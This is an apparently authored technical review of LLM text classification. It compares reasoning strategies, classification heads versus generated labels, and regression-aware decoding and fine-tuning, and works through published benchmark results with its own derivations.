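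The abstract describes the larger models' gains from chain-of-thought and voting as "typically +1% to +3%", but the results for individual models don't support this. Across the 25 combinations of five larger models and five datasets, chain-of-thought lowered the score in ten, added less than 1 point in nine, added 1 to 3 points in only three, and added more than 3 points in the other three, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. The average change was +0.5 points, or −0.3 without DeepSeek-V3.2. Measured in relative percentages, four combinations fall in the 1–3% range instead of three.

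The table gives the change in macro-F1 relative to direct answering, averaged over GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max.

| Strategy | AG News | TREC | SST-2 | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Voting | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Long chain-of-thought | +1.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| Tree search | −6.6 | −9.8 | −4.4 | −0.6 | +2.6 |

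Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4.6 points on irony with chain-of-thought, the largest drop among these models. It may have reasoned even when prompted for a direct answer, because it reasons internally unless a developer turns this off. On AG News it used about 380 tokens per article for a direct answer, assuming 500 articles, compared with 79 for GPT-5.2.

### Does reasoning detect more sarcasm?

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks. The larger models' results with ordinary chain-of-thought don't show this, since the average gain was 0.9 points on the two objective datasets and 0.2 on the three subjective ones. The results with long chain-of-thought fit this conclusion better, but only on irony and sarcasm. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2 improved on both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max got worse on both.

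The largest gains came from small models on iSarcasmEval. With direct answering, Qwen3-8B classified only 32% of the tweets correctly and Gemma-3-4B only 29%. The test set contains 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic texts, labelled by their writers (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022, *SemEval-2022 Task 6*). Answering "not sarcastic" every time would give an accuracy of 85.7% and a macro-F1 of 46.2. Only three results in the benchmark beat that accuracy, all from GPT-5.2.

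An accuracy of 32% means that Qwen3-8B called most ordinary tweets sarcastic. The exact rates follow from the published scores. If a model finds *t* of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flags *f* of the others, its accuracy is (*t* + 1,200 − *f*) / 1,400. Macro-F1 gives a second equation in *t* and *f*. Solving the two equations gives the last three columns below, assuming every reply contained a readable label. All figures are percentages.

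| Model and method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sarcastic tweets found | Other tweets flagged | F1 for sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 32.1 | 32.0 | 99 | 79 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, chain-of-thought | 58.6 | 53.0 | 84 | 46 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 77.5 | 62.1 | 48 | 18 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain-of-thought | 56.2 | 52.2 | 96 | 50 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 58.8 | 53.7 | 89 | 46 | 38 |
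| DeepSeek-V3.2, long chain-of-thought | 70.9 | 64.0 | 95 | 33 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 82.8 | 75.0 | 94 | 19 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2, long chain-of-thought | 86.5 | 79.4 | 97 | 15 | 67 |

With chain-of-thought, Qwen3-8B flagged far fewer ordinary tweets but also missed more sarcastic ones. Using the "sarcastic" label less often could produce both changes without any improvement in recognizing sarcasm. Most of the 21-point rise in macro-F1 came from the "not sarcastic" class. Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged many more tweets of both kinds, and its macro-F1 fell by 10 points while its F1 for sarcasm stayed at 38. In these two models, reasoning mainly changed how often they answered "sarcastic", and whether the scores rose or fell depended on how often each model had given that answer without reasoning.

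By contrast, with long chain-of-thought, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 found more of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged fewer of the others, which is evidence that reasoning improved detection. Abu Farha and colleagues report a sarcasm F1 of 35 for a fine-tuned BERT and 60.5 for the winning team in 2022, which combined three fine-tuned encoders. GPT-5.2 matched the winner with direct answers and no training examples.

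### Why tree search failed

Tree search lowered GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 82.75 to 47.95 on AG News and from 85.35 to 53.50 on TREC. Guo and colleagues attribute such drops to noise from branching and to errors that build up along a branch. In one of their examples, annotators had labelled an article about wireless broadband in an Indian state "Sci/Tech". The direct answer matched that label, but tree search led to "World", apparently because the reasoning focused on the location. A 35-point drop on an easy task could also come from how the software extracted and combined the answers.

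The published scores contain a sign of parsing failures. Suppose a two-class test has *E* errors, and the model is right on *t* texts of one class and *n* of the other. If every reply has a readable label, each error counts once against each class, so

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2t}{2t+E} + \frac{2n}{2n+E}\right) \le \frac{t+n}{t+n+E} = \text{accuracy}$$

For a given number of errors, the left side is largest when *t* and *n* are equal, and then it equals accuracy. A macro-F1 above accuracy therefore means that some replies had no readable label. Gemma-3-4B's tree search on sarcasm has an accuracy of 21.79% and a macro-F1 of 22.68, so part of its low score comes from unreadable output. Macro-F1 also exceeds accuracy for some direct answers, including those of GPT-5.2 on SST-2 (94.53% accuracy and 95.26 macro-F1), so the derived sarcasm rates are approximate too.

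Unreadable replies probably don't fully explain the drop. They should lower scores about as much on film reviews as on news, but GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on SST-2 (film reviews) and 35 on AG News. The way tree search aggregates branches may also contribute. It keeps the highest-scoring branch, and a model rating lines of reasoning may prefer an elaborate argument for the wrong topic to an obvious one for the right topic. More classes also allow more wrong branches. GPT-5.2 lost less than 1 point on AG News and gained slightly on TREC, so a strong enough model can avoid the large drop.

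The limit of 512 tokens per request may also have cut off some replies before they reached a label. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how much this can lower accuracy in mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved 65.2% of a set of school problems when it reasoned first within 512 tokens, compared with 87.0% when it answered directly within 256. Reasoning chains for classifying a tweet are much shorter, and Qwen3-8B's ordinary chain-of-thought averaged only about 150 tokens per text, including the prompt. Truncation is more likely in tree search because one reply may have to develop or compare several branches. Counting the unreadable and truncated replies would show how much of the collapse came from the software rather than the reasoning.

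### Models with a reasoning switch

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. Switching this mode tests the effect of reasoning better than adding a sentence to the prompt, because developers have trained the model to reason in that mode. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven such models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on three sentiment datasets. The table shows how many points F1 changed when thinking was on. The last column compares the two modes, each with the number of demonstrations that worked best for it.

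| Dataset | Classes | Average change, zero-shot | Range, zero-shot | Average change, best number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +2.1 | −0.3 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 5 | +0.5 | −10.2 to +12.2 | −3.0 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 27 | +4.3 | −6.1 to +16.0 | +3.4 |

The abstract reports that reasoning lowered F1 on two-class sentiment by up to 19.9 points. That figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which differ in training, and the gap disappeared when both models were given demonstrations. Within a single model, turning thinking on never lowered the score on IMDB by more than 2.2 points.

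Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of classes grows. GoEmotions does show the most consistent gains, with six of seven models improving. But the three datasets also differ in subject and kind of text, so the number of classes may not be the cause. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found a contrary result when Qwen3 models had to match German tumour diagnoses to medical codes. Thinking mode did not improve their accuracy and often lowered it. This is likely because telling disappointment from sadness involves weighing evidence in the text, while assigning a medical code depends on recalling it.

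Results for stronger models are similarly mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, against the best non-reasoning models on five datasets. The reasoning models were usually slightly ahead, but McNemar's test found a significant difference in only one of four sets of comparisons, and in that set on two datasets. Gains were larger in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical alerts into five classes. Thinking added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. The models have to combine several kinds of evidence in this task because the alerts are not plain text.

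Reasoning should help most when a label depends on several conditions, as with a content policy that has exceptions. The two-part moral questions and legal arguments that Sprague and colleagues list fit this idea. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports a result that also fits, using questions about sentences with nested clauses. Thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% on the hardest questions about plausible sentences at the deepest nesting. Long written rules often have the same nested structure, but applying a policy is a different task from answering questions about a sentence. A direct test would turn thinking on and off while varying the number of conditions in the rules.

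### Higher accuracy, fewer detections

Hallucination detection is a common task with several things to check. A model reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the source supports the answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning on this task and on detecting unsafe text. Reasoning usually raised accuracy on both, but it usually did worse than answering directly when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, a stricter condition that matters for filters. Under that condition, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B found 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

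The cause is overconfidence. Chegini and colleagues got a graded score by comparing the probabilities of the two labels when the model answered. After writing an argument for one label, the model gives that label a probability close to 1, even when the argument is wrong. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Raising the threshold therefore can't separate false alarms from correct detections.

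This does not happen on every dataset. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with at most 1% false alarms. The model made so few mistakes with reasoning there that overconfidence did little damage. Averaging the scores from both modes raised detection to 79.2%, but required running the model twice. Anyone who needs a ranking or an adjustable threshold should therefore test how reasoning affects detection at a low false-alarm rate, since detection can fall even when accuracy rises.

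### The token cost

Guo and colleagues give the tokens GPT-5.2 used in an average run over one dataset, counting both input and output.

| Strategy | Tokens per run | Multiple of direct answering | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 81,667 | 1.0 | 87.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 170,244 | 2.1 | 87.1 |
| Long chain-of-thought | 298,577 | 3.7 | 89.0 |
| Voting | 1,058,046 | 13.0 | 87.7 |
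| Tree search | 1,404,805 | 17.2 | 88.0 |
| Graph-of-thought | 1,467,153 | 18.0 | 88.7 |

Long chain-of-thought was the best use of extra tokens. It averaged 89.0, higher than voting and the two search methods, with less than a third of their tokens. Four demonstrations with ordinary chain-of-thought also averaged 89.0. The same combination raised Qwen3-8B's average to 81.0, compared with 78.0 for zero-shot voting and 65.8 for zero-shot direct answers. Using the demonstrations requires labelled examples, which the zero-shot strategies don't need.

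The token counts are less reliable for comparing one model with another. Kimi K2's count for direct answers on AG News is about 13 tokens per article, assuming 500 articles, but the articles themselves are longer than that. The count must leave out some or all of the input, which makes the relative increase in tokens from reasoning look much larger.

How much reasoning adds to the cost also depends on input length. In the conversation tests of *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), reasoning raised Gemma-4-31B's output by a factor of 3.7, from 344 tokens to about 1,270. The inputs were about 9,000 tokens long, so total tokens rose by only about 10%, though the cost would usually rise by more because providers charge more for output than for input. When a model classifies a tweet, the input is short and the label is only a few tokens, so reasoning can easily make up most of the cost.

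Generating those tokens also takes time. On GoEmotions with no demonstrations, thinking made Huang and Wang's seven models 5 to 26 times slower. In the tumour-coding study, thinking took more than 100 times as long as answering directly, which took a fraction of a second, and the researchers ran thinking mode on only a tenth of the test data.

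## A classification head against a generated label in patent classification

A fine-tuned model can return a label without reasoning first, which avoids generating most of the tokens. A decoder fine-tuned as a classifier can either score each class with a classification head or generate the label as text. Published comparisons of the two methods disagree, partly because they also changed other settings.

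### From a hidden state to class scores

As a decoder reads a text, it computes a hidden state for each token, a list of *d* numbers that represents the token in its context. A head takes one hidden state *h* and computes a score for every class:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

*W* has one row of *d* weights per class, and *b* has one number per class. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, −log *p* for the correct class, averaged over the training texts.

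Suppose the hidden state of the film review had only two numbers, (2, −1). Let the row for "positive" be (0.5, −0.5), the row for "negative" be (−0.3, 0.4), and *b* be zero. The scores are then 1.5 and −1.0, and the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. If "positive" is correct, a training step moves its row slightly toward the hidden state and the "negative" row slightly away from it, both in proportion to the remaining error of 0.08. The step uses the same error to adjust the LoRA matrices, which moves the hidden states of the two classes apart. A row moves toward a hidden state only when the training text belongs to its class, so the row for a rare class gets few of these updates.

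The head usually takes the last token's hidden state as input. Each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. Pooling instead combines the hidden states of all tokens, for example by averaging them. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared these options for LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2. Accuracy was 96.7% with the last token, 95.5% with the maximum of each hidden-state value across all tokens, and 55.9% with the average.

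In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) found that averaging the hidden states worked about as well as using the last token on two sets of patents. They also tried a trainable summary token before the text, as in BERT, which scored 0.301 on one set and 0 on the other. They attribute this to limited training. A simpler explanation is that the first token in a decoder cannot attend to anything after it, so its hidden state is the same for every patent.

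### A vocabulary layer is also a head

Fine-tuning a decoder to generate labels uses the same kind of loss, added up over the label's tokens, ℓ₁ to ℓ_L:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(\ell_t \mid \text{prompt}, \ell_1, \dots, \ell_{t-1})$$

The probabilities come from the decoder's vocabulary layer, which works like a classification head with one row of weights per token. In Gemma-2B, this layer has 256,000 rows of 2,048 weights, or about 524 million weights (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025, *Sparsity May Be All You Need*). A two-class head replaces them with 4,096 weights.

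If every label is a single token and the decision rule compares only those tokens, the two methods compute class scores in the same way. They differ mainly in the initial values of the weight rows used to compute those scores. A new head starts with random rows, and Rios and colleagues made theirs so small that the untrained model gave both classes equal probability. The vocabulary rows for "Positive" and "Negative" come from pretraining, so they already carry some of the words' meaning. For models trained to follow instructions, Rios and colleagues combined the two methods by copying the rows for words such as "Yes" and "No" into the head.

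*SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) tested how much the label's meaning matters. Llama 3.3 70B was given pairs of texts from RTE and asked whether the first implied the second. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 91.3% with the labels A and B, 85.5% with Y and N, and 44.7% when Y meant "no" and N meant "yes". After fine-tuning on about 2,400 pairs, accuracy was between 94.0% and 95.4% for all six sets of labels tested. A meaningful label therefore helps most when there is little training data, and a few thousand examples can teach a model to use even a misleading one.

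On the same task, Berdichevsky and colleagues found that their method learned faster than a new linear head and stayed more accurate throughout training. They used identical training settings for both, but a head that starts from random weights may need a different learning rate.

A generating model, unlike a head, can write something other than a valid label, but it can handle several tasks if the user changes the prompt. *Koa-decision* (2026) gives this flexibility as a reason to generate one-token labels instead of training a head for each task. Training only a head can also damage the model's other abilities. In *CLSGen* (2026), a model had almost completely lost its ability to generate text after 11 passes through the training data.

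### Patents with one label or several

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two methods on patents. Their single-label dataset is a company's private collection about data storage and networking, with five classes, 1,481 training texts and 400 test texts. Their multi-label dataset comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and has 14 classes, 1,731 training texts and 533 test texts. The contents of this second set are unclear because the paper lists classes such as "Artificial Iris" and "Smart Eyewear" in one place but describes chemistry and mechanical engineering as common classes in another.

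When a patent can have several labels, the classification head makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. It converts each class's score z to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), and assigns every label whose probability is above 0.5. The generating model writes a list of labels. The metric is micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all classes before computing F1. When every text has one label and receives one prediction, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

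The table shows the five models that Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained both with a classification head and to generate the label. They trained each classification-head version at LoRA ranks 8 and 16, and each label-generating version at rank 64.

| Model | One label: head, rank 8 | Head, rank 16 | Generation | Several labels: head, rank 8 | Head, rank 16 | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
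| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.592 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.785 | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.819 |

On the single-label set, the best classification head scored 0.860, compared with 0.853 for the best generating model and 0.854 for PatentBERT, an encoder adapted to patents. The head's lead over the generating model is about three of the 400 test patents. On the multi-label set, the best generating model scored highest at 0.819, compared with 0.797 for the best head and 0.806 for the best encoder.

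These figures compare different models as well as different methods. In same-model comparisons, the rank-16 head beat generation for three of five models on the single-label set and two of five on the multi-label set. The single-label averages depend on whether Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is included, since it scored about 0.60 with a head and 0.80 by generation. Generation leads the rank-16 heads by 0.81 to 0.79 with that model included, but the heads lead by 0.84 to 0.82 without it. Yousefiramandi and Cooney say the model failed to converge with a head, meaning training never reached a good solution, but they don't establish why.

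### Reruns, failed runs and unequal settings

Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained the rank-8 Llama-3.2-3B head again for their significance tests, and its score on the multi-label set rose from 0.785 to 0.858. This increase of 0.073 is more than twice the best generating model's earlier lead of 0.034, so the head now scores higher than that model.

They attribute the difference to a separate training run. But in their pooling experiment, the same model and rank averaged 0.866 over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a score of 0.785. Something in the data, the training or the scoring probably changed.

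The difference was not significant on either set (McNemar's test, p = 0.24 with one label and 0.51 with several). These tests used the new head, which scored 0.873 on the single-label set, so they don't apply directly to the table. The multi-label test also used a different generating model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 95% confidence interval for the head's lead there runs from −0.003 to +0.047, so the data are compatible with no difference or a fairly large advantage for the head.

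The Llama-3.2-3B head failed altogether in one of four runs on the single-label set and three of four on the multi-label set. All four runs of each generating model in the significance tests converged. Yousefiramandi and Cooney excluded runs with an F1 below 0.5 from their averages, which hides a practical disadvantage of the head, since a user might have to train it several times to get one good model. The size of this disadvantage is unclear because the same head had no failures on the same two sets in the pooling experiment.

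It is also unclear whether the scores in the table come from a single run or are averages over four runs, because the paper describes them both ways. A single run on 400 single-label patents can only give a multiple of 0.0025. PatentBERT's score of 0.854 is not such a multiple, so at least some of the scores must be averages.

The training settings differed too. The models with heads had 5.6 to 42 million trainable weights and the generating models had 45 to 168 million, nearly all in the LoRA matrices. The researchers trained the models with heads for up to 20 passes through the data, stopping when they no longer improved, and kept the best version. They trained the generating models for a fixed five passes. The generating models' larger LoRA rank may have helped them, while choosing the best version probably helped the models with heads.

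Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that generation needs at least 100 million trained weights to compete on the multi-label set. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't train the five models to generate at rank 8 or 16. In their wider test of 20 models, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.81 by generation with 32 million trained weights, higher than any head in the table. It is a much larger model, but its score shows that 100 million trained weights are not a general requirement.

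### The format of a generated label

The generating models' scores depended heavily on the required answer format. When Mistral-7B answered with letters, it scored 0.753 on the single-label set and 0.262 on the multi-label set. With full label names it scored 0.785 and 0.277, and with a JSON list 0.850 and 0.838. Yousefiramandi and Cooney explain that the strict parser often couldn't read letters or full label names when there were several labels, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong.

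The drop to 0.262 is therefore little evidence of how well the model had learned to classify patents. Berdichevsky and colleagues found a difference of only 1.4 points between label sets after fine-tuning, using a decision rule that compared the probabilities of the allowed labels. The patent paper also describes restricting the output to valid labels. If the software had done this in the format experiment, most of the parsing failures should not have occurred.

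A poor setup may also explain why early work found a large advantage for heads. In Li and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-2-7B reached 95.4% accuracy on AG News with a head and 52.4% with generation. Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran both methods on the same benchmark, and all their models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 except one head that failed to train, so generative models can clearly learn this task. Their best head, at 0.929, was still less accurate than the older LLaMA-2 head, which suggests that training settings can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

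### Tests with more similar settings

Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, trained four Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using the same LoRA settings for the classification head and the generated label. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the head scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher on four benchmarks and slightly lower on the fifth. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, none of the ten differences was significant. Sood and Savelka suggest that larger models are better at connecting an answer in the prompt with its letter.

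Their head takes each candidate answer as a separate input and gives it a single score, so it can use the answer's wording. The head in the patent study is not given the names of its classes. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of model size than about ordinary text classification.

Sood and Savelka also found that a model has to be scored in the way it was trained. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 90.8% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, when they used its trained head. Its accuracy was 59.2% when they ignored the head and compared the probabilities of the endings.

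In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a task with very little data. People described a picture aloud, and the models used the transcripts to classify each speaker as cognitively impaired or not. The dataset had 116 speakers for training, 50 for choosing settings and 71 for testing. Both methods used the same prompt. The table gives F1 for the impaired class.

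| Model | Generation | Head |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.06 | 0.82 |

Generation did better than the classification head on four of the five models, but the test set is small. For LLaMA 3B, the gap corresponds to about six speakers. Under McNemar's exact test, a gap of six would be significant only if the head also misclassified every speaker that the generating model misclassified.

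The head was also unusually large for 116 training examples. Its three layers add at least 1.7 million weights to LLaMA 3B, compared with about 6,000 for a single linear layer. A simpler head might have done better.

MedAlpaca, a model trained on medical text, could do the task with a classification head, scoring an F1 of 0.82, but it scored only 0.06 when generating the label. A model would get 0.06 if it found one of the 35 impaired speakers and called everyone else healthy. Taherinezhad and colleagues suggest that MedAlpaca had trouble producing the label token, but their decision rule compared only the probabilities of "AD" and "Healthy", so the model didn't have to write a readable answer. The fine-tuning prompt asked for "ADRD" instead of "AD", and if MedAlpaca splits "ADRD" into different tokens, the rule may have used the wrong probability.

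### Generative classifiers and the amount of training data

An older line of research suggests that generative classifiers do better with few examples and discriminative ones with many. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested this on nine text classification benchmarks, with training sets from 128 examples up to the full data. "Generative" has a different meaning here. A generative classifier learns how probable a text is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

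$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid \text{label})\,P(\text{label})$$

For the film review, a generative classifier would put each label in front of the text and choose the label that makes the review most probable. A discriminative classifier directly learns the probability of a label given the text. A classification head and a decoder trained only on label tokens both do this, so both methods in the patent study are discriminative.

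The results depended on model size. With 12 layers, the generative models beat an encoder with a classification head when examples were scarce, but their lead shrank as the data grew. With one layer, all the models scored close to chance on small training sets, and only the encoder kept improving with more data. Kasa and colleagues also tested a decoder that puts the label after the text, the closest of their models to the models that generate labels in the patent study. It generally did worse than the label-first version with little data, and its results varied more, but it did better with plenty of data.

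They trained every model from scratch. A pretrained decoder has already learned to predict text, whether the researcher then adds a head or trains it to write labels. The advantage of generative classifiers on small training sets is therefore not evidence that a pretrained decoder needs fewer examples when trained to generate labels than when trained with a head.

### When each method is likely to win

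Generation is the better first choice when there are few examples per class and the labels are meaningful words, because the model doesn't have to learn every class from random weights. The cognitive-screening results fit this, although they are weak evidence. The classification head's weak performance on the 151 classes of Clinic-150 in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments also fits. Generation also suits a model that has to do several tasks.

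A classification head is more attractive for a small model with thousands of labelled texts, particularly if the labels are arbitrary codes or the output must always be a valid class. It can also be faster. On the single-label patents, Mistral-7B classified 0.73 texts per second with a head and 0.23 by generation. Both were much slower than ModernBERT, a recent encoder, which classified 93 texts per second and scored 0.852.

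Needing probabilities is a weaker reason to choose a head. A model that generates one-token labels can supply them too. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that their head's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 points on average on the single-label set, and they did not measure this gap for generation.

For models with several billion weights and a few thousand examples, neither a classification head nor a generated label is reliably more accurate. Rios and colleagues copied the label words' rows into a head, which could give it meaningful starting weights and guarantee a valid output. They did not compare this with random rows on the same model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

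## Regression heads and other ways to predict a score

In patent classification, one wrong class usually counts the same as any other. Some benchmarks instead use labels on a scale, such as essay grades, star ratings or sentence similarity scores. If a reviewer gave 5 stars, predicting 4 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1. Training methods, decision rules and metrics differ in whether they account for the size of the mistake.

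### Four ways to get a score

A model can write the score as text, such as "4" or "3.75", which a parser converts to a number. Researchers who fine-tune a model to do this usually minimize cross-entropy on the tokens of the correct number. This loss does not depend on how far the wrong scores are from the correct one. If the correct score is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69 whether the rest of the probability is on 2 or on 5.

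Another way is to average the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. A model that gives 4 and 5 equal probability then predicts 4.5.

A regression head is built like a classification head but has only one output, ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the model's hidden state. Training usually minimizes the squared error, (y − ŷ)². If the correct score is 5, predicting 4 gives a squared error of 1 and predicting 1 gives 16. The head can return any number, including one outside the scale.

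Finally, the levels can serve as ordinary classes, but here too the training loss ignores their order. On a scale from 0 to 100, many levels may have few or no training examples.

### The best prediction depends on the metric

Suppose a model gives score 1 a probability of 0.4, score 4 a probability of 0.3 and score 5 a probability of 0.3. The most likely score is 1 and the mean is 3.1. For any prediction *v*, the expected squared error is

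$$\mathbb{E}[(y-v)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + (\mu - v)^2$$

where μ is the mean. The variance doesn't depend on *v*, so the mean is the best prediction. Here the variance is 3.09, which is the expected squared error of predicting 3.1. Predicting 1 adds (3.1 − 1)² = 4.41, for a total of 7.5.

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a prediction slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it, so the two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

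| Prediction | Chance of being exactly right | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely score) | 40% | 2.10 | 7.50 |
| 4 (median) | 30% | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| 3.1 (mean) | 0% | 1.68 | 3.09 |
| 3 (rounded mean) | 0% | 1.70 | 3.10 |

Rounding the mean gives 3, a score to which the model assigns no probability. Under the model's probabilities, predicting 3 nearly minimizes expected squared error, but its expected accuracy is zero.

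### Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa

Many score-prediction benchmarks report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predictions follow a straight-line relationship with the true scores. Adding 1 to every prediction, or doubling them all, does not change the correlation. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of the predictions and the true scores.

Essay-scoring researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement for ordered grades. For *n* essays it is

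$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (y_i-\hat{y}_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error. The denominator is the mean squared error after pairing every prediction with every true grade, which is what random matching would produce on average. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than random matching gives 0.

Take four essays with true grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and three programs that grade them differently.

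| Predicted grades | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The program that grades every essay one point too high has the highest correlation and kappa. The one that avoids extreme grades has the lowest squared error, and the one with a single large mistake has the highest accuracy.

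*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that predicting the mean, which minimizes squared error, also maximizes Pearson correlation. It doesn't maximize kappa, because means vary less than the true grades, which lowers kappa. If the predictions are accurate means and have a correlation of 0.6 with the true grades, kappa is 0.53, ignoring rounding. Stretching the predictions away from their average until they vary as much as the true grades raises kappa to 0.60, but also raises the squared error by a quarter. Choosing how far to stretch them requires labelled validation data.

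### Averaging without further training

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, turned this reasoning into a decision rule called RAIL. It chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss ℓ under the model's own probabilities:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_v \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, v)$$

With squared error, the best prediction is the weighted average $\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,y$. A model can in principle write infinitely many numbers, so the researchers estimated this average either from 16 sampled answers, giving extra weight to the more probable ones, or from the probability of each number on a fixed grid.

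They tested RAIL on STSB, where people rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and on the star ratings of Amazon reviews, with 1,500 test examples from each. The table compares RAIL with the model's ordinary output, which takes the most probable token at each step, for three sizes of Google's PaLM-2. RAIL returns the mean on STSB because the metric is root mean squared error (RMSE), and the median on the Amazon reviews because the metric is mean absolute error.

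| Model size | STSB, ordinary output | STSB, mean | Amazon, ordinary output | Amazon, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (XXS) | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Small (S) | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Large (L) | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The gains are modest and shrink as the model grows. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes concentrate their probability on fewer scores, which leaves less to average. The grid was less reliable than sampling. With FLAN-T5 XL, an older Google model, it raised the RMSE on STSB from 0.713 to 0.741, while sampling lowered it to 0.676.

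Averaging can only be as good as the probabilities. If a model rates every essay too generously, so will its average.

### Training the average

Fine-tuning can correct the probabilities, but cross-entropy is a poor match for squared error. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, proved that a small error in the probabilities can produce a large error in the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model can be within 0.01 of the true distribution, by a standard measure of distance, and still have an average that is off by 2.5 points. Their method, RAFT, therefore trains the average directly:

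$$\ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(y^* - \sum_{y \in \text{grid}} p(y \mid x)\,y\Big)^2$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct score. The grid can be coarse, because any number on the scale is a weighted average of the two ends. For example, a probability of 0.325 on score 1 and 0.675 on score 5 gives an average of 3.7. But RAFT's loss constrains only the average, so the individual probabilities may no longer reflect how likely each score is, and the score with the highest probability may be a bad prediction.

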